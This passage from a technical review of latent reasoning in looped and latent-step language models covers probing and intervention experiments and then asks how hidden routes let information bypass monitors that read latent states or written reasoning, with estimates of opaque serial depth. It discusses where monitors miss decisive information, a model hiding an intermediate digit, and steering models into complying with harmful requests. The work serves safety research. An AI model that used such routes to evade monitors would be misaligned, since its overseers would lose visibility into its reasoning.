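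A repeating cycle is compatible with both storage and rebuilding, since the state has the same content after passes 20 and 21 in either case. The analysis of stability by Blayney and colleagues gives a hint about which is more likely. For models that don't normalise the residual stream, they write the update as

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e + R(x_t, e)$$

where $A$ carries over the old state, $B$ brings in the prompt, and $R$ is the nonlinear part of what the layers compute. The spectral radius of $A$, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines how quickly the carried-over part fades in the long run. In the converted Llama it is 0.48. A value that started in the slowest-fading direction, and that the layers never rewrote, would shrink to $0.48^5$, or about 2.5% of its original size, after five passes. For a value to last longer, the layers would have to keep refreshing it.

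Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae models with this radius set by hand. At 1.0, where old content doesn't fade, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse when the model ran for more passes than in training. At 0.25, the model was stable, but only 0.4% of an unrefreshed value would remain after four passes. So there may be a trade-off between keeping old results and running stably for many passes. They didn't test whether a later pass uses any particular early value, and they leave open whether stability helps or restricts reasoning.

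### Old values that remain readable

Tasks with known intermediate values give a more direct view. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models the links of a 16-node cycle in random order and asked where a walk of a given length would end. Their main model repeated a four-layer block eight times without re-injection. It moved forward about one node per pass, while models with fewer passes than the walk had hops made several hops in one pass.

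In one trained model, the output head, applied after each pass, predicted the current node and never gave more than 10% probability to a node the walk had already left. A probe could still read such a node for about two more passes. Like the spare copies of 22 in CODI, these old nodes remained in the state without visibly affecting the output.

Sesodia and colleagues then replaced the state at the answer position with the one from a second prompt, which had the same cycle but a different start. In two of three training runs, the model always gave the second prompt's answer if the copy came after pass 2 or later. In the third run, it did so only if the copy came after pass 6 or later. The original start node was still in the prompt, so the later passes evidently didn't use it. But the copied state contained any old nodes along with the current one, and they didn't erase an old node separately.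 Copying from a prompt with a different cycle gave the expected combined answer in only one of five runs.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, used chains of facts that the model had memorised. The prompt gave a starting entity and ten relations, and the model had six passes to find the final entity. They copied values from a donor chain at a single position, and only along the directions that encoded the latest entity. The model then gave the donor chain's answer in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the pass. From pass 2 onwards, copying along random directions produced that answer far less often. At pass 1 it did so in 51% of cases, so the effect at that pass is less specific to the entity directions.

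In a control from the same study, the donor had reached the same entity through different relations. The model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases from pass 2 onwards, and in at least 98% when the whole vector at that position was replaced. The rest of the computation therefore depends very little on any record at that position of the relations used to reach the entity. But Massoli and colleagues changed only the latest entity, so their results don't show whether a later pass uses an earlier entity stored elsewhere.

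### A value can be present and no longer usable

Liang, Jin and Pan's *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with values that seem to persist. They trained two kinds of small looped model on short chains and tested them on longer ones. One kind re-injects the prompt and keeps the current entity at a fixed position, where each pass overwrites it. The other embeds the prompt once and writes each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it, so the old results remain.

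One experiment tested whether later passes could use the trail as a store. It compared two versions of an entity from the trail, one taken just after the model had computed it and one taken after further passes, by placing each where the model would apply the next relation. The older version still decoded to the right entity 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the correct next entity was 0.038 with that version, compared with 0.650 with the newer one.

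A single direction accounted for the difference. Adding it to the older version raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from the fresh version lowered the score to 0.031. Relations in the re-injecting model behaved similarly. At one position beyond the training length, replacing a relation's vector with its version from two passes later cut accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the corresponding direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, while adding a random direction of the same length didn't help.

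Erasing an old entity from the trail might therefore change nothing, even though a probe can easily decode it. But Liang and colleagues tested old entities for only one purpose, applying the next relation. A model might still be able to use them for something else, such as a comparison.

These looped models also provide a case missing from the work on CODI. On the multiply-and-add task, the re-injecting model succeeded with a prime modulus, 11, and most of the chain of intermediate values was visible. It also succeeded with modulus 50, but the early values were hard to read. This supports the idea that a model drops early values when the arithmetic makes them unnecessary, although the model failed to extend to longer chains with the other primes tested.

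Relying on the current state also makes long chains less reliable. In the model that leaves a trail, the probability of the correct entity fell from 0.98 at hop 5 to 0.71 at hop 16 of a 29-hop chain, and errors tended to persist. If each hop had a 2% chance of going wrong and the model never recovered, only 55% of 30-hop chains would be correct at every hop. A latent-step model could in principle recover by going back to an undamaged copy in its cache.

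### How the entering state selects what a pass does

Besides values, the state carries information that affects what the next pass computes. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, studied models that follow links in a graph and found that the same layers sometimes advance one node and sometimes two. They froze a model's layers and trained a linear map to adjust the state before one extra pass. The map acts on each position separately, so it can't look up links in the graph by itself. With one map, the extra pass advanced one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without it, and with a different map it advanced two nodes in 98.2% of cases.

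To find out how the entering state selects the next move, they ran both versions on the same graph and exchanged their attention weights but not their values. One mixed run computes $A_{\text{two}}V_{\text{one}}$, with weights from the two-node run and values from the one-node run. Averaged over three models, this exchange raised the share of two-node answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse exchange raised the share of one-node answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The entering state therefore selects the next move largely by changing where attention reads.

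Ouro gave a similar result after light fine-tuning on sentences about people passing a letter to one another. It answered 251 of 256 eight-step questions correctly with the trained map and none without it. Copying only the attention weights of sixteen heads from the run with the map into the run without it produced 248 correct answers.

An early pass could therefore affect a distant one by leaving a signal about where to look, without passing on the value. Erasing the signal would then have an effect even though erasing the value would not. Wu and colleagues don't show that models do this over long distances. They added the adjustment themselves, immediately before the pass it controlled, and its control weakened with repetition, with accuracy down to 56.3% by the third use of the one-node map.

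### A task that needs an old value

Each hop in these studies' walks and chains needs only the current node or entity and the next link or relation, so a model can discard earlier results and still solve the task. Finding no reuse of distant results on such tasks doesn't show that looped models are incapable of it.

A better task would ask the model to walk ten hops and report whether the tenth node has a higher number than the sixth. If the model has ten passes and makes one hop in each, it reaches the sixth node after pass 6 and has too few passes left to repeat that part of the walk. The experimenter could replace the sixth node with another in the model's state after pass 8. If the model had stored the sixth node, the comparison should change in a predictable way while a probe still finds the correct tenth node. The test would need a model that takes only one hop per pass, since a model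 that takes several could find the sixth node again in time.

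## Controls that separate a real route from a look-alike

Decoding the number 40 from state 2 of a latent model and again from state 5 doesn't prove that a skip link carried it between them. The 40 in state 2 may be a copy that the model never uses, like the late copies of 22 in Liang and Pan's model. The model may have computed the 40 in state 5 from the prompt. The same two 40s may also appear in a model without latent feedback, in which case the feedback doesn't explain them. And if overwriting state 2 changes the answer, the reason may simply be that the model can't handle the overwritten state as input.

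Telling these cases apart requires control models as well as interventions. Aswal and colleagues used both in June 2026 to test two well-known claims about latent reasoning.

### The scratchpad and the parallel search

The scratchpad claim concerns CODI. Shen and colleagues decoded intermediate results from its latent states, and the workshop paper *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025) argued that the model alternates between storing values and computing with them. The idea has spread beyond arithmetic. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, describes latent thoughts as "widely treated as an active scratchpad". If CODI alternated this way, a stored value would have to get past a computing step to reach its next use, so skip links could be part of its normal operation.

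The search claim concerns Coconut on ProsQA, the graph task. Hao and colleagues observed that early latent states spread probability over several concepts near the start of the graph, and later states concentrated it on those that lead to the target. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores everything one link away before anything two links away. On this account, the latent steps form a chain because each step extends the set of concepts reached by the previous one.

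### Models without the supposed mechanism

Aswal and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with Coconut and CODI, separately for ProsQA and GSM8K, along with two controls. The pause control keeps Coconut's format and staged training but replaces the fed-back state at each latent position with a learned vector, similar to Hao and colleagues' filler-token variant. The curriculum control keeps the feedback but gives each update a 30% chance of using a training stage other than the current one. Aswal and colleagues also gave latent positions to the original GPT-2 and to a GPT-2 trained to reason in writing, neither of which had trained with them.

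A pattern that appears in the pause control doesn't require feedback, and one that changes in the curriculum control depends on how the stages were ordered. The same comparison would be useful for the influence matrix of Li and colleagues, because low locality in the pause control would mean that feedback doesn't cause it.

However, the pause control can't rule out skip links, because it leaves open all the attention routes between latent positions that a skip link would use. A suitable control would instead keep the feedback and train the model with every latent position blocked from attending to earlier latent positions. If that model did equally well, the task wouldn't require skip links, though a model that had them might still use them.

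### The search pattern without feedback

To look for the search pattern, Aswal and colleagues stopped each model after a number of latent steps, added the word "Every", and recorded the probability of each concept that was the same number of links from the start. The percentages below are the share of problems in which the most probable of these concepts leads to the target. The second number measures how evenly the probability is spread over these concepts, from 0 if one concept has all of it to 1 if all are equally likely.

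| Latent steps | Coconut | Pause control | Curriculum control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1%, 0.47 | 64.9%, 0.51 | 90.7%, 0.46 |
| 2 | 63.2%, 0.48 | 71.6%, 0.48 | 89.1%, 0.32 |
| 3 | 85.2%, 0.26 | 88.6%, 0.23 | 86.6%, 0.37 |
| 4 | 92.9%, 0.14 | 97.3%, 0.13 | 70.9%, 0.38 |

Coconut behaves as the search account predicts, and so does the pause control, even though it has no feedback. The curriculum control has feedback but gets worse with depth. In versions built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the pause control again matches Coconut, but the curriculum control no longer reverses the pattern.

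The probabilities behind the first row also weaken the search account. After one latent step, Coconut assigned the concepts one link away a combined probability of less than 1%, so the spread of 0.47 describes how that negligible amount was divided among them. Untrained GPT-2 answered only 2.4% of these questions correctly, yet it ranked a concept that leads to the target above the others in 68.8% of cases, slightly more often than Coconut did.

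Coconut's high accuracy on ProsQA isn't good evidence of search either. In experiments by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Coconut on GPT-2 scored 98.0%, while a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately scored 76.0%. But only Coconut had trained on written solutions. So they also trained models on the same data that could answer immediately, after written steps or after latent steps. With Coconut's method, immediate answers were as accurate as answers after latent steps, and with CODI's the gap was at most 0.4 points. Coconut's original advantage therefore probably came from its training data.

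### The alternating pattern in arithmetic

Aswal and colleagues applied the logit lens to GSM8K problems at seven successive points, numbered 0 to 6, in the latent sequence. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the decoded tokens included an intermediate result from the written solution.

| GPT-2 model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 75.1 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.4 | 70.8 | 0.5 | 70.1 | 41.5 |
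| Coconut | 29.4 | 73.0 | 19.7 | 71.6 | 30.4 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 45.4 |
| Pause control | 65.4 | 65.6 | 64.3 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| Trained on written reasoning | 51.6 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 10.3 | 39.4 | 12.1 | 36.2 | 28.2 |

CODI alternates very regularly, but the model trained only on written reasoning alternates less sharply at the same points. The pattern may come from the training text, in which numbers alternate with symbols. The pause control has the most hits and doesn't alternate, but it solves only 26.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI.

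In the Llama versions, CODI's strict alternation disappeared, and the lens's hit rate was a poor guide to accuracy. Untrained Llama had about the same overall hit rate as CODI (30.7% against 30.2%) but solved 7.7% of the problems, compared with CODI's 44.6%. The curriculum control had a hit rate of only 9.0% but solved 51.7%, more than any other latent model in the study.

Aswal and colleagues also checked the order of the results by comparing each readout with the written step of the same number. For CODI, the match rate was 63.9% at the first readout, 0.1% at the second and 15.3% at the third. The match rate declined in every trained model, which they take as evidence against an ordered scratchpad. It is weak evidence against alternation, because a model that wrote its results in perfect order at every second position would also fail this test. Short solutions also have fewer steps than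 there are readouts, so their later readouts have no step to match.

The lens can miss a result stored in another form, so CODI's values may pass through the states at points 1, 3 and 5 even though the rates there are near zero. An apparent jump from point 0 to point 2 may therefore be a chain through point 1.

### Removing the latent steps

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the latent steps from the trained GPT-2 models and measured accuracy again.

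| Model | Graph questions, intact | Graph questions, steps removed | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Curriculum control | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On the graph questions, only the curriculum control lost more than a fraction of a point. Their experiment with corrupted inputs also suggests that the answer comes from the prompt. Going by the average KL divergences in their appendix, restoring Coconut's prompt positions removed about 90% of the corruption's effect on the graph questions, while restoring all the latent positions removed about 7%. On arithmetic, restoring the prompt positions removed 52% of the effect and restoring the latent positions removed 69%. For CODI on arithmetic, the figures were 60% for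 the prompt positions and 48% for the latent positions.

The drop in Coconut's arithmetic accuracy to 7.7% when its latent states are removed overstates how much information those states supply. Hao and colleagues got 16.5% from a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately, so removing the states does more than withhold their content. By the end of its training, Coconut always has latent states before its answer, and it may perform badly simply because they are missing.

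A more selective intervention avoids this problem. For each latent state, Aswal and colleagues used gradients to find the directions that most affect the model's error on the correct answer. In Coconut on arithmetic, there were about 127 such directions out of 768. Setting the state to zero along only these directions cut accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, while doing so along the same number of random directions left it at 34.6%. The random directions should contain about as much of a state's length as the sensitive ones, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference, and Coconut's arithmetic does depend on what is in these states.

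A model can depend on latent positions even without feedback from the top layer to the bottom. In the Llama version of the pause control, removing these positions cut arithmetic accuracy from 26.8% to 3.9%. Extra positions give a model more room to compute, with or without feedback.

### Why unchanged accuracy can hide an influence

On arithmetic, the curriculum control relies heavily on its latent states when they are present, but gets its answers some other way when they are missing. When Aswal and colleagues left the states in place and zeroed only the sensitive directions, accuracy fell to 9.9%, compared with 28.9% when they zeroed random directions. Removing the latent steps entirely raised accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, which on its own would suggest that the states were useless or harmful.

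The model may respond to missing latent states by writing out its steps, since the curriculum control keeps returning to the early stages of Coconut's training, which still include written steps. If so, its accuracy should be close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 trained to reason in writing. The length of its outputs would show whether it is writing out steps.

Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel. If an intervention made 100 correct answers wrong and 100 wrong answers correct, accuracy would stay the same even though at least 200 answers had changed. On arithmetic, CODI lost 297 correct answers and gained 72 when its latent steps were removed, while the curriculum control lost 74 and gained 184. Cancellation can't explain Coconut's result on the graph questions, where removing the steps made one correct answer out of 500 wrong and corrected none.

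Aswal and colleagues looked for the latent states' influence on answers by strengthening the sensitive part of each state instead of removing it. Multiplying that part by 100 changed 34.4% of Coconut's answers on the graph questions, compared with 1.2% for random directions. They conclude that latent states can influence a model's answers to different degrees, rather than being simply used or ignored.

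This shows that the latent states can steer the answer, but not that they normally do. The sensitive part makes up only 2.6% of a state's length on this task, so the multiplication makes it more than twice as long as the whole original state. Multiplying it by 5 changed no answers.

On arithmetic, large multipliers change many of the models' answers, whichever direction is used. At a factor of 100, the sensitive directions changed 40.0% of CODI's answers, while random directions changed 94.4%. Without the random control, the 40.0% would look like strong evidence of steering.

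### Predicting a state from the ones before it

The architecture makes every latent state a function of the prompt and all earlier states, but a simpler rule might describe a trained model well enough. To find out, Aswal and colleagues fitted one map for all problems from the previous $n$ states to the next:

$$h_t \approx f(h_{t-1}, \dots, h_{t-n}), \qquad n = 1, \dots, 5$$

With $n = 1$, the map sees only the previous state. They tried a linear map and a small neural network, and scored the predictions on new problems with

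$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (h - \hat h)^2}{\sum (h - \bar h)^2}$$

for each number in the vector, where $\hat h$ is the prediction and $\bar h$ the average, and then averaged over the numbers. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. For comparison, they also scored a prediction that just copies the previous state.

| GPT-2 model and task | Copy the previous state | Linear map | Small network |
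|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, graph questions | 0.992 | 0.653 | 0.477 |
| CODI, graph questions | 0.813 | 0.621 | 0.884 |
| Coconut, arithmetic | −0.658 | 0.256 | 0.428 |
| CODI, arithmetic | −0.683 | 0.395 | 0.480 |

Coconut's states hardly change from one step to the next on the graph questions, but they change a lot on arithmetic, where even the best map explains less than half of the variation.

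Comparing $n = 1$ with larger values would show whether earlier states add anything. The published scores, including those in the appendix, are averages over all five values of $n$, so they don't allow this comparison. Even separate scores would be hard to compare directly. With six states, $n = 1$ gives five predictions per problem, while $n = 5$ gives only one, for the last state, which may be unusually easy or hard to predict.

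Even if adding earlier states clearly improves the prediction of a later one, that doesn't establish a skip link. Suppose the prompt contains two unrelated numbers, and the model copies the first into state 1, the second into state 2, and the first again into state 3, each time straight from the prompt. State 1 then predicts state 3 perfectly, while state 2 doesn't predict it at all. But changing state 1 wouldn't change state 3, because no information passes between them. An earlier state can also improve the prediction just because the fitted map is too simple to extract what the previous state contains.

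A real skip link can also leave prediction unchanged. Take

$$h_2 = 2h_1, \qquad h_3 = h_2 + h_1$$

In every ordinary run, $h_3$ is exactly 1.5 times $h_2$, so adding $h_1$ to the map from $h_2$ to $h_3$ doesn't predict $h_3$ any better. But if an experimenter raises $h_1$ by 1 and holds $h_2$ fixed, $h_3$ rises by 1.

A high score for the whole vector may also be a poor measure of the part that matters. On the graph questions, copying scores 0.992 for Coconut's full state but 0.775 within the roughly 12 sensitive directions. A link that affected only those directions would barely change the overall score.

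### Placeholders and verified traces

Other researchers disagree about whether latent states contain reasoning at all. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call Coconut's latent tokens "uninterpretable placeholders". They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic problems, to reason either in writing or through five latent states. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and swapped the reasoning between questions.

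The swap lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points with written reasoning, but changed it by at most 3.4 points with latent reasoning. It still changed 8% to 23% of the latent models' answers, so the latent states had some influence. A second run without a swap would show how many answers change anyway.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the models comply with harmful requests by pushing their internal vectors away from the direction that marks a request as harmful. In the two Llama models, this succeeded in 50% and 58% of cases when they pushed the vectors for the written reasoning, and in at most 5% when they pushed the latent states. In the Qwen model, the two rates were similar, at 11.9% and 9.6%. The comparison is also uneven because written reasoning usually has many more than five tokens to push.

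The larger problem is that the models learned to use latent states on logic problems but were tested on general knowledge and harmful requests, for which they may never have learned to put anything useful in those states. The experiments are good evidence that these models answer mainly from the prompt on these tests, but much weaker evidence about a model tested on the task it was trained for.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Coconut relies on shortcuts when the correct options in a multiple-choice test follow a pattern, or when a passage full of related information precedes an open question. These are two more ways the prompt can supply the answer. This finding would be evidence against latent reasoning in particular only if a matched model without latent steps relied less on the same shortcuts.

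Dilgren and Wiegreffe come closer to the opposite view, at least for arithmetic. In their stricter method, they take the top number the lens decodes at a latent step and look for a calculation that would produce it. In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, 30 could be 10 minutes times 3 crosswords. They then change an operand in the prompt. If each crossword took 12 minutes, the decoded 30 should become 36. They make three such changes for every step and build a full solution from the steps that pass.

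For Coconut on GPT-2, this produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when one of the three changes had to succeed, 84% when two did, and 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on Llama. The test used 460 problems chosen so that every number was distinct and a single token.

They also measured how often their search for known solutions succeeds by accident by searching for solutions borrowed from unrelated problems. These turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when any of five counted. In both CODI models and in Coconut on Llama, the search found a complete solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers when it could take operands from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when every operand had to appear in the latent states. The latent states seem to hold results without the numbers used to compute them,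 as one would expect if the model takes the operands directly from the prompt.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested small models on the arithmetic they were trained for, where removing the latent steps clearly hurts performance. Their method still can't identify a route, since changing the prompt affects every state that attends to it. The pause control would be a good test because it had a higher hit rate on GPT-2 than either latent design, so it might also yield verified solutions without any feedback.

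### A checklist for a claimed skip link

1. State what counts as a node. Otherwise a jump between latent states may be an ordinary step between layers, or the reverse.
2. Restore everything in between that later steps can read, including the cached keys and values. This catches a chain that looks like a jump.
3. Replace the early value with one from another problem and predict the new result in advance. If the later state and the answer don't follow, the value was readable but unused. If the answer changes to something unrelated, the intervention may just have broken the model.
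4. Make a random change of the same size. If it does as much damage, the effect isn't specific to the value.
5. Change the latent state while the original prompt stays in place. This catches two states that agree only because both read the same number from the prompt.
6. Alter the latent states' content as well as deleting them. Deletion alone can miss a dependence, as it did in the curriculum control, because the model may switch to another route.
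7. Count the answers that change in each direction. Accuracy alone misses gains and losses that cancel.
8. Test the link with the other routes intact and with them changed. This catches backups and interactions that make a real link look idle.
9. Look for the same pattern in an untrained model, a pause control and a model with a different curriculum. This catches patterns that come from the readout, the format or the order of training.
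10. Train a control that keeps the feedback but can't attend to earlier latent positions. If it performs as well, the claim that the task requires the link is wrong.
11. Repeat the test on another training run and another base model. CODI's alternation looked like a property of the method until it disappeared on Llama.

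## What skipped steps mean for monitoring

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. To read hidden reasoning, a monitor could choose some latent states and turn them into words. But the monitor may miss decisive information if that information skips the chosen states.

### A point on every route

A monitor has complete coverage only if every route from the input to the answer passes through at least one point it reads. In graph theory, a set of points that blocks every route in this way is a vertex cut. The monitor also has to interpret what it reads, but better interpretation doesn't help with a route that avoids all of those points.

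No set of latent states in Coconut or CODI meets this condition. As Aswal and colleagues write it, the probability of an answer $y$ depends on the prompt $x$ as well as on the latent steps, which for six states amounts to

$$p(y \mid x,\ h_1, \dots, h_6)$$

Answer tokens can attend directly to the prompt, so even a monitor that read all six states perfectly would miss information that bypasses them. Trained models use this route. For example, Liang and Pan's CODI model used it for the last number in its arithmetic problems.

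The monitor can also read the prompt and the answer, but not what the model did between them. Suppose a model screens job applications, and the applicant's age goes straight from the prompt to the answer while the latent states hold a fair comparison of qualifications. The monitor can read the age and the rejection, but nothing it reads shows that one affected the other.

An experimenter could test a monitor's coverage by adapting path patching. The experimenter holds everything the monitor reads at its original values, changes one detail in the prompt, and lets the rest of the model recompute. If the answer changes, the detail affected it through a route the monitor doesn't read.

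Plain looped models are easier to monitor fully, because every route information can take through the model includes the state after each pass, taken at all token positions. Re-injecting the prompt lets information bypass that state.

### Closing the route from the prompt

A developer could block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, which would force the information through the latent steps. The monitor would still have to read all six states, because the prompt reaches each one directly and each can pass information directly to the answer. Information could therefore go through any one state and skip the other five.

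To give the monitor a single place to read, the developer would also have to let the answer tokens attend only to the last latent position. That position attends directly to the prompt and can store information from it, so the monitor would have to read the position's keys and values in every layer. The strictest design would discard the cache and give the answer tokens only the final latent state. In the smallest GPT-2, the 768 numbers in that state would then have to hold everything the answer needs from the question.

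Blocking the route would probably reduce accuracy, especially on long prompts, but it is uncertain by how much. Blocking it in a finished model would show how much that model relies on it. Measuring how much accuracy the design itself loses would require training a model with the block from the start.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses a different bottleneck for written reasoning, in which a paraphraser rewrites the text every few steps and the model continues from the new version. The paper proposes this to remove hidden codes from the wording. It should also close part of the hidden channel, because the model has to compute new keys and values from the rewritten text. Frequent paraphrasing greatly increases the compute needed to run a model, since it can't reuse its cache, and rewording can moderately lower the accuracy of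 models that haven't been trained for it. The prompt also stays available to the model throughout.

### How much can happen between readable points

If some routes go unread, it matters how much computation fits on them. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure. They treat the model as a circuit of small operations and mark the points that a person could read, which always include the prompt and the output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points that has no other readable point along the way:

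$$\text{Depth} = \min_{C}\ \max_{P}\ \text{length}(P)$$

Here $P$ runs over the unread paths in a circuit $C$, and $C$ runs over the circuits that compute the same function as the model. The circuits must be limited in size, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any computation with a shallow one.

Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer adds 2 to the depth. The second adds 4, for a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function. The output adds 3, for a total depth of 9.

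Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical for a real model, so published figures are upper bounds on depth. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound for a context of $T$ tokens is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, or 4,490 at the full 32,768 tokens. A long context therefore adds very little depth, while each latent step adds another pass through the model.

Opaque depth measures serial work because complexity theorists believe shallow circuits can't solve some problems, including certain kinds of planning, however wide they are. If that carries over to language models, a model with low opaque depth has to write down part of any long calculation or plan.

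### What skip links change

In the earlier example of a model with 12 layers and six latent states, one pass at the opening marker turns the prompt into state 1, five more produce states 2 to 6, and a seventh carries state 6 to the first token of the answer. The longest route therefore runs through $7 \times 12 = 84$ layers, including any that leave the information unchanged. The shortest route goes directly from the prompt to the answer through 12 layers.

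Skip links can't lengthen the longest route, because they only add shortcuts past some states. But they reduce what a monitor gains from reading a state. The table gives the longest unread stretch, in layers, for a monitor that can read certain states perfectly.

| States the monitor can read | If each state depends only on the one before | If skip links are open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 84 |
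| State 3 | 48 | 72 |
| States 2, 4 and 6 | 24 | 48 |
| All six | 12 | 12 |

In a strict chain, reading state 3 divides the computation into stretches of 36 and 48 layers. With skip links, information can bypass state 3 and travel through the other five states, which leaves 72 layers unread.

If all six states are readable, the longest unread stretch is 12 layers, the same as in an ordinary GPT-2 without latent steps. Reading the states therefore still misses the direct route from the prompt, but that route has room for only one pass of computation. This limit is more reassuring for elaborate plans, which probably need more than one pass, than for decisions influenced by an applicant's age, which can take very little computation.

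### What counts as readable

All of these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether someone who sees only a given point can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training optimised that point to do. For example, text that a model learned to produce by imitating people should keep roughly its human meaning, unless later training changes that meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat Coconut's latent states as unreadable in their calculations, but note that the logit lens might make some of them readable.

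Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turn the second approach into a rule that a developer can apply before training. A point counts as readable if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the output as a different kind of data. Training must also be unable to send gradients back through the point. Coconut's states fail because they can be arbitrary vectors and training sends gradients through them.

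Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't disqualify written reasoning under this rule, even if the text becomes garbled. This makes the rule easier to apply, but a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

They also allow each operation to do more, which lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B to 1,954. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and context length $S$, they give the approximation

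$$\text{Depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

For the smallest GPT-2 with a context of 1,024 tokens, this measure is about 800 for one pass and 5,600 for the seven passes of the version with six latent steps. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000, so the six-step version is well within the range of ordinary models. With a thousand latent steps, the model would reach about 800,000.

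Depth has grown slowly in open models, roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth would double every three to four years if current trends continued, while a switch to latent reasoning could multiply it immediately.

The measure can also give misleadingly high scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high mainly because of a normalisation routine. This routine repeats many small steps on 16 numbers and adds 12,200 to the total. Sheffield and colleagues accept that it can't do any dangerous reasoning and call the high score a flaw in their definition.

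### DiffusionGemma

The choice of readable points matters most for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that drafts a block of 256 tokens at once and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe what passes from one step to the next. It consists of the current draft and, for each position, a vector that averages the embeddings of possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

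$$s = \sum_v p_v\, e_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $e_v$ is its embedding. The draft is readable, but the vector can encode several alternatives that don't appear in it. The estimates below are all upper bounds at maximum context.

| Model and assumption | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between steps are readable | 23,571 |
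| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is therefore either 1.1 or 28.6 times as deep as its ordinary counterpart. The larger figure assumes that the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues kept only the information about the few tokens with a probability above 3%. This didn't lower performance on coding, maths and science tests. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched, or were similar in meaning to, the final token at that position or a nearby one. Because "nearby" included ten positions on either side, some matches may be accidental.

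The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the less readable part of the vectors on these tests. The unmodified model may still put important information there, but a developer who wanted to prevent that could deploy the restricted version. Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because pretraining never gave these mixtures of embeddings a human meaning.

DiffusionGemma's design also makes it easier to monitor fully than Coconut. Each revision step receives the prompt and the latest draft and vectors, but no cache of earlier revisions, so only information from the prompt can skip a revision. The restriction to likely tokens therefore forces all other information through a bottleneck between steps, with no measured loss of performance. That result doesn't show how closing the prompt route would affect performance.

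A monitor that reads only the finished text can still miss a step. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". On standard tests of monitoring, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. This may partly be because its answers in those tests ran over many blocks, and each block begins only after the previous one is finished and readable.

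### Written reasoning has unread routes too

Written reasoning doesn't meet the coverage condition either. While a model writes its answer, it attends to the keys and values at every earlier position, and these depend on hidden states that the text doesn't show. For example, the model could store a number in the hidden states at the word "therefore" and never write it down.

Written reasoning can still expose long serial calculations, even though it doesn't carry all the information. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a token, so information that bypasses the text passes through the layers at most once, however long the text is.

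Some looped designs would remove this advantage. If passes at different depths shared stored keys and values, unread results could return to an earlier stage at the next token, so opaque depth would grow with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues list this as a very large increase in opaque depth.

Bürger and colleagues' experiment on thyroid diagnosis found small direct effects, but it counted the stored keys and values as part of the reasoning. A monitor reads only the text, so it may miss more than those figures suggest.

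### Evidence from GPT-6 Astra

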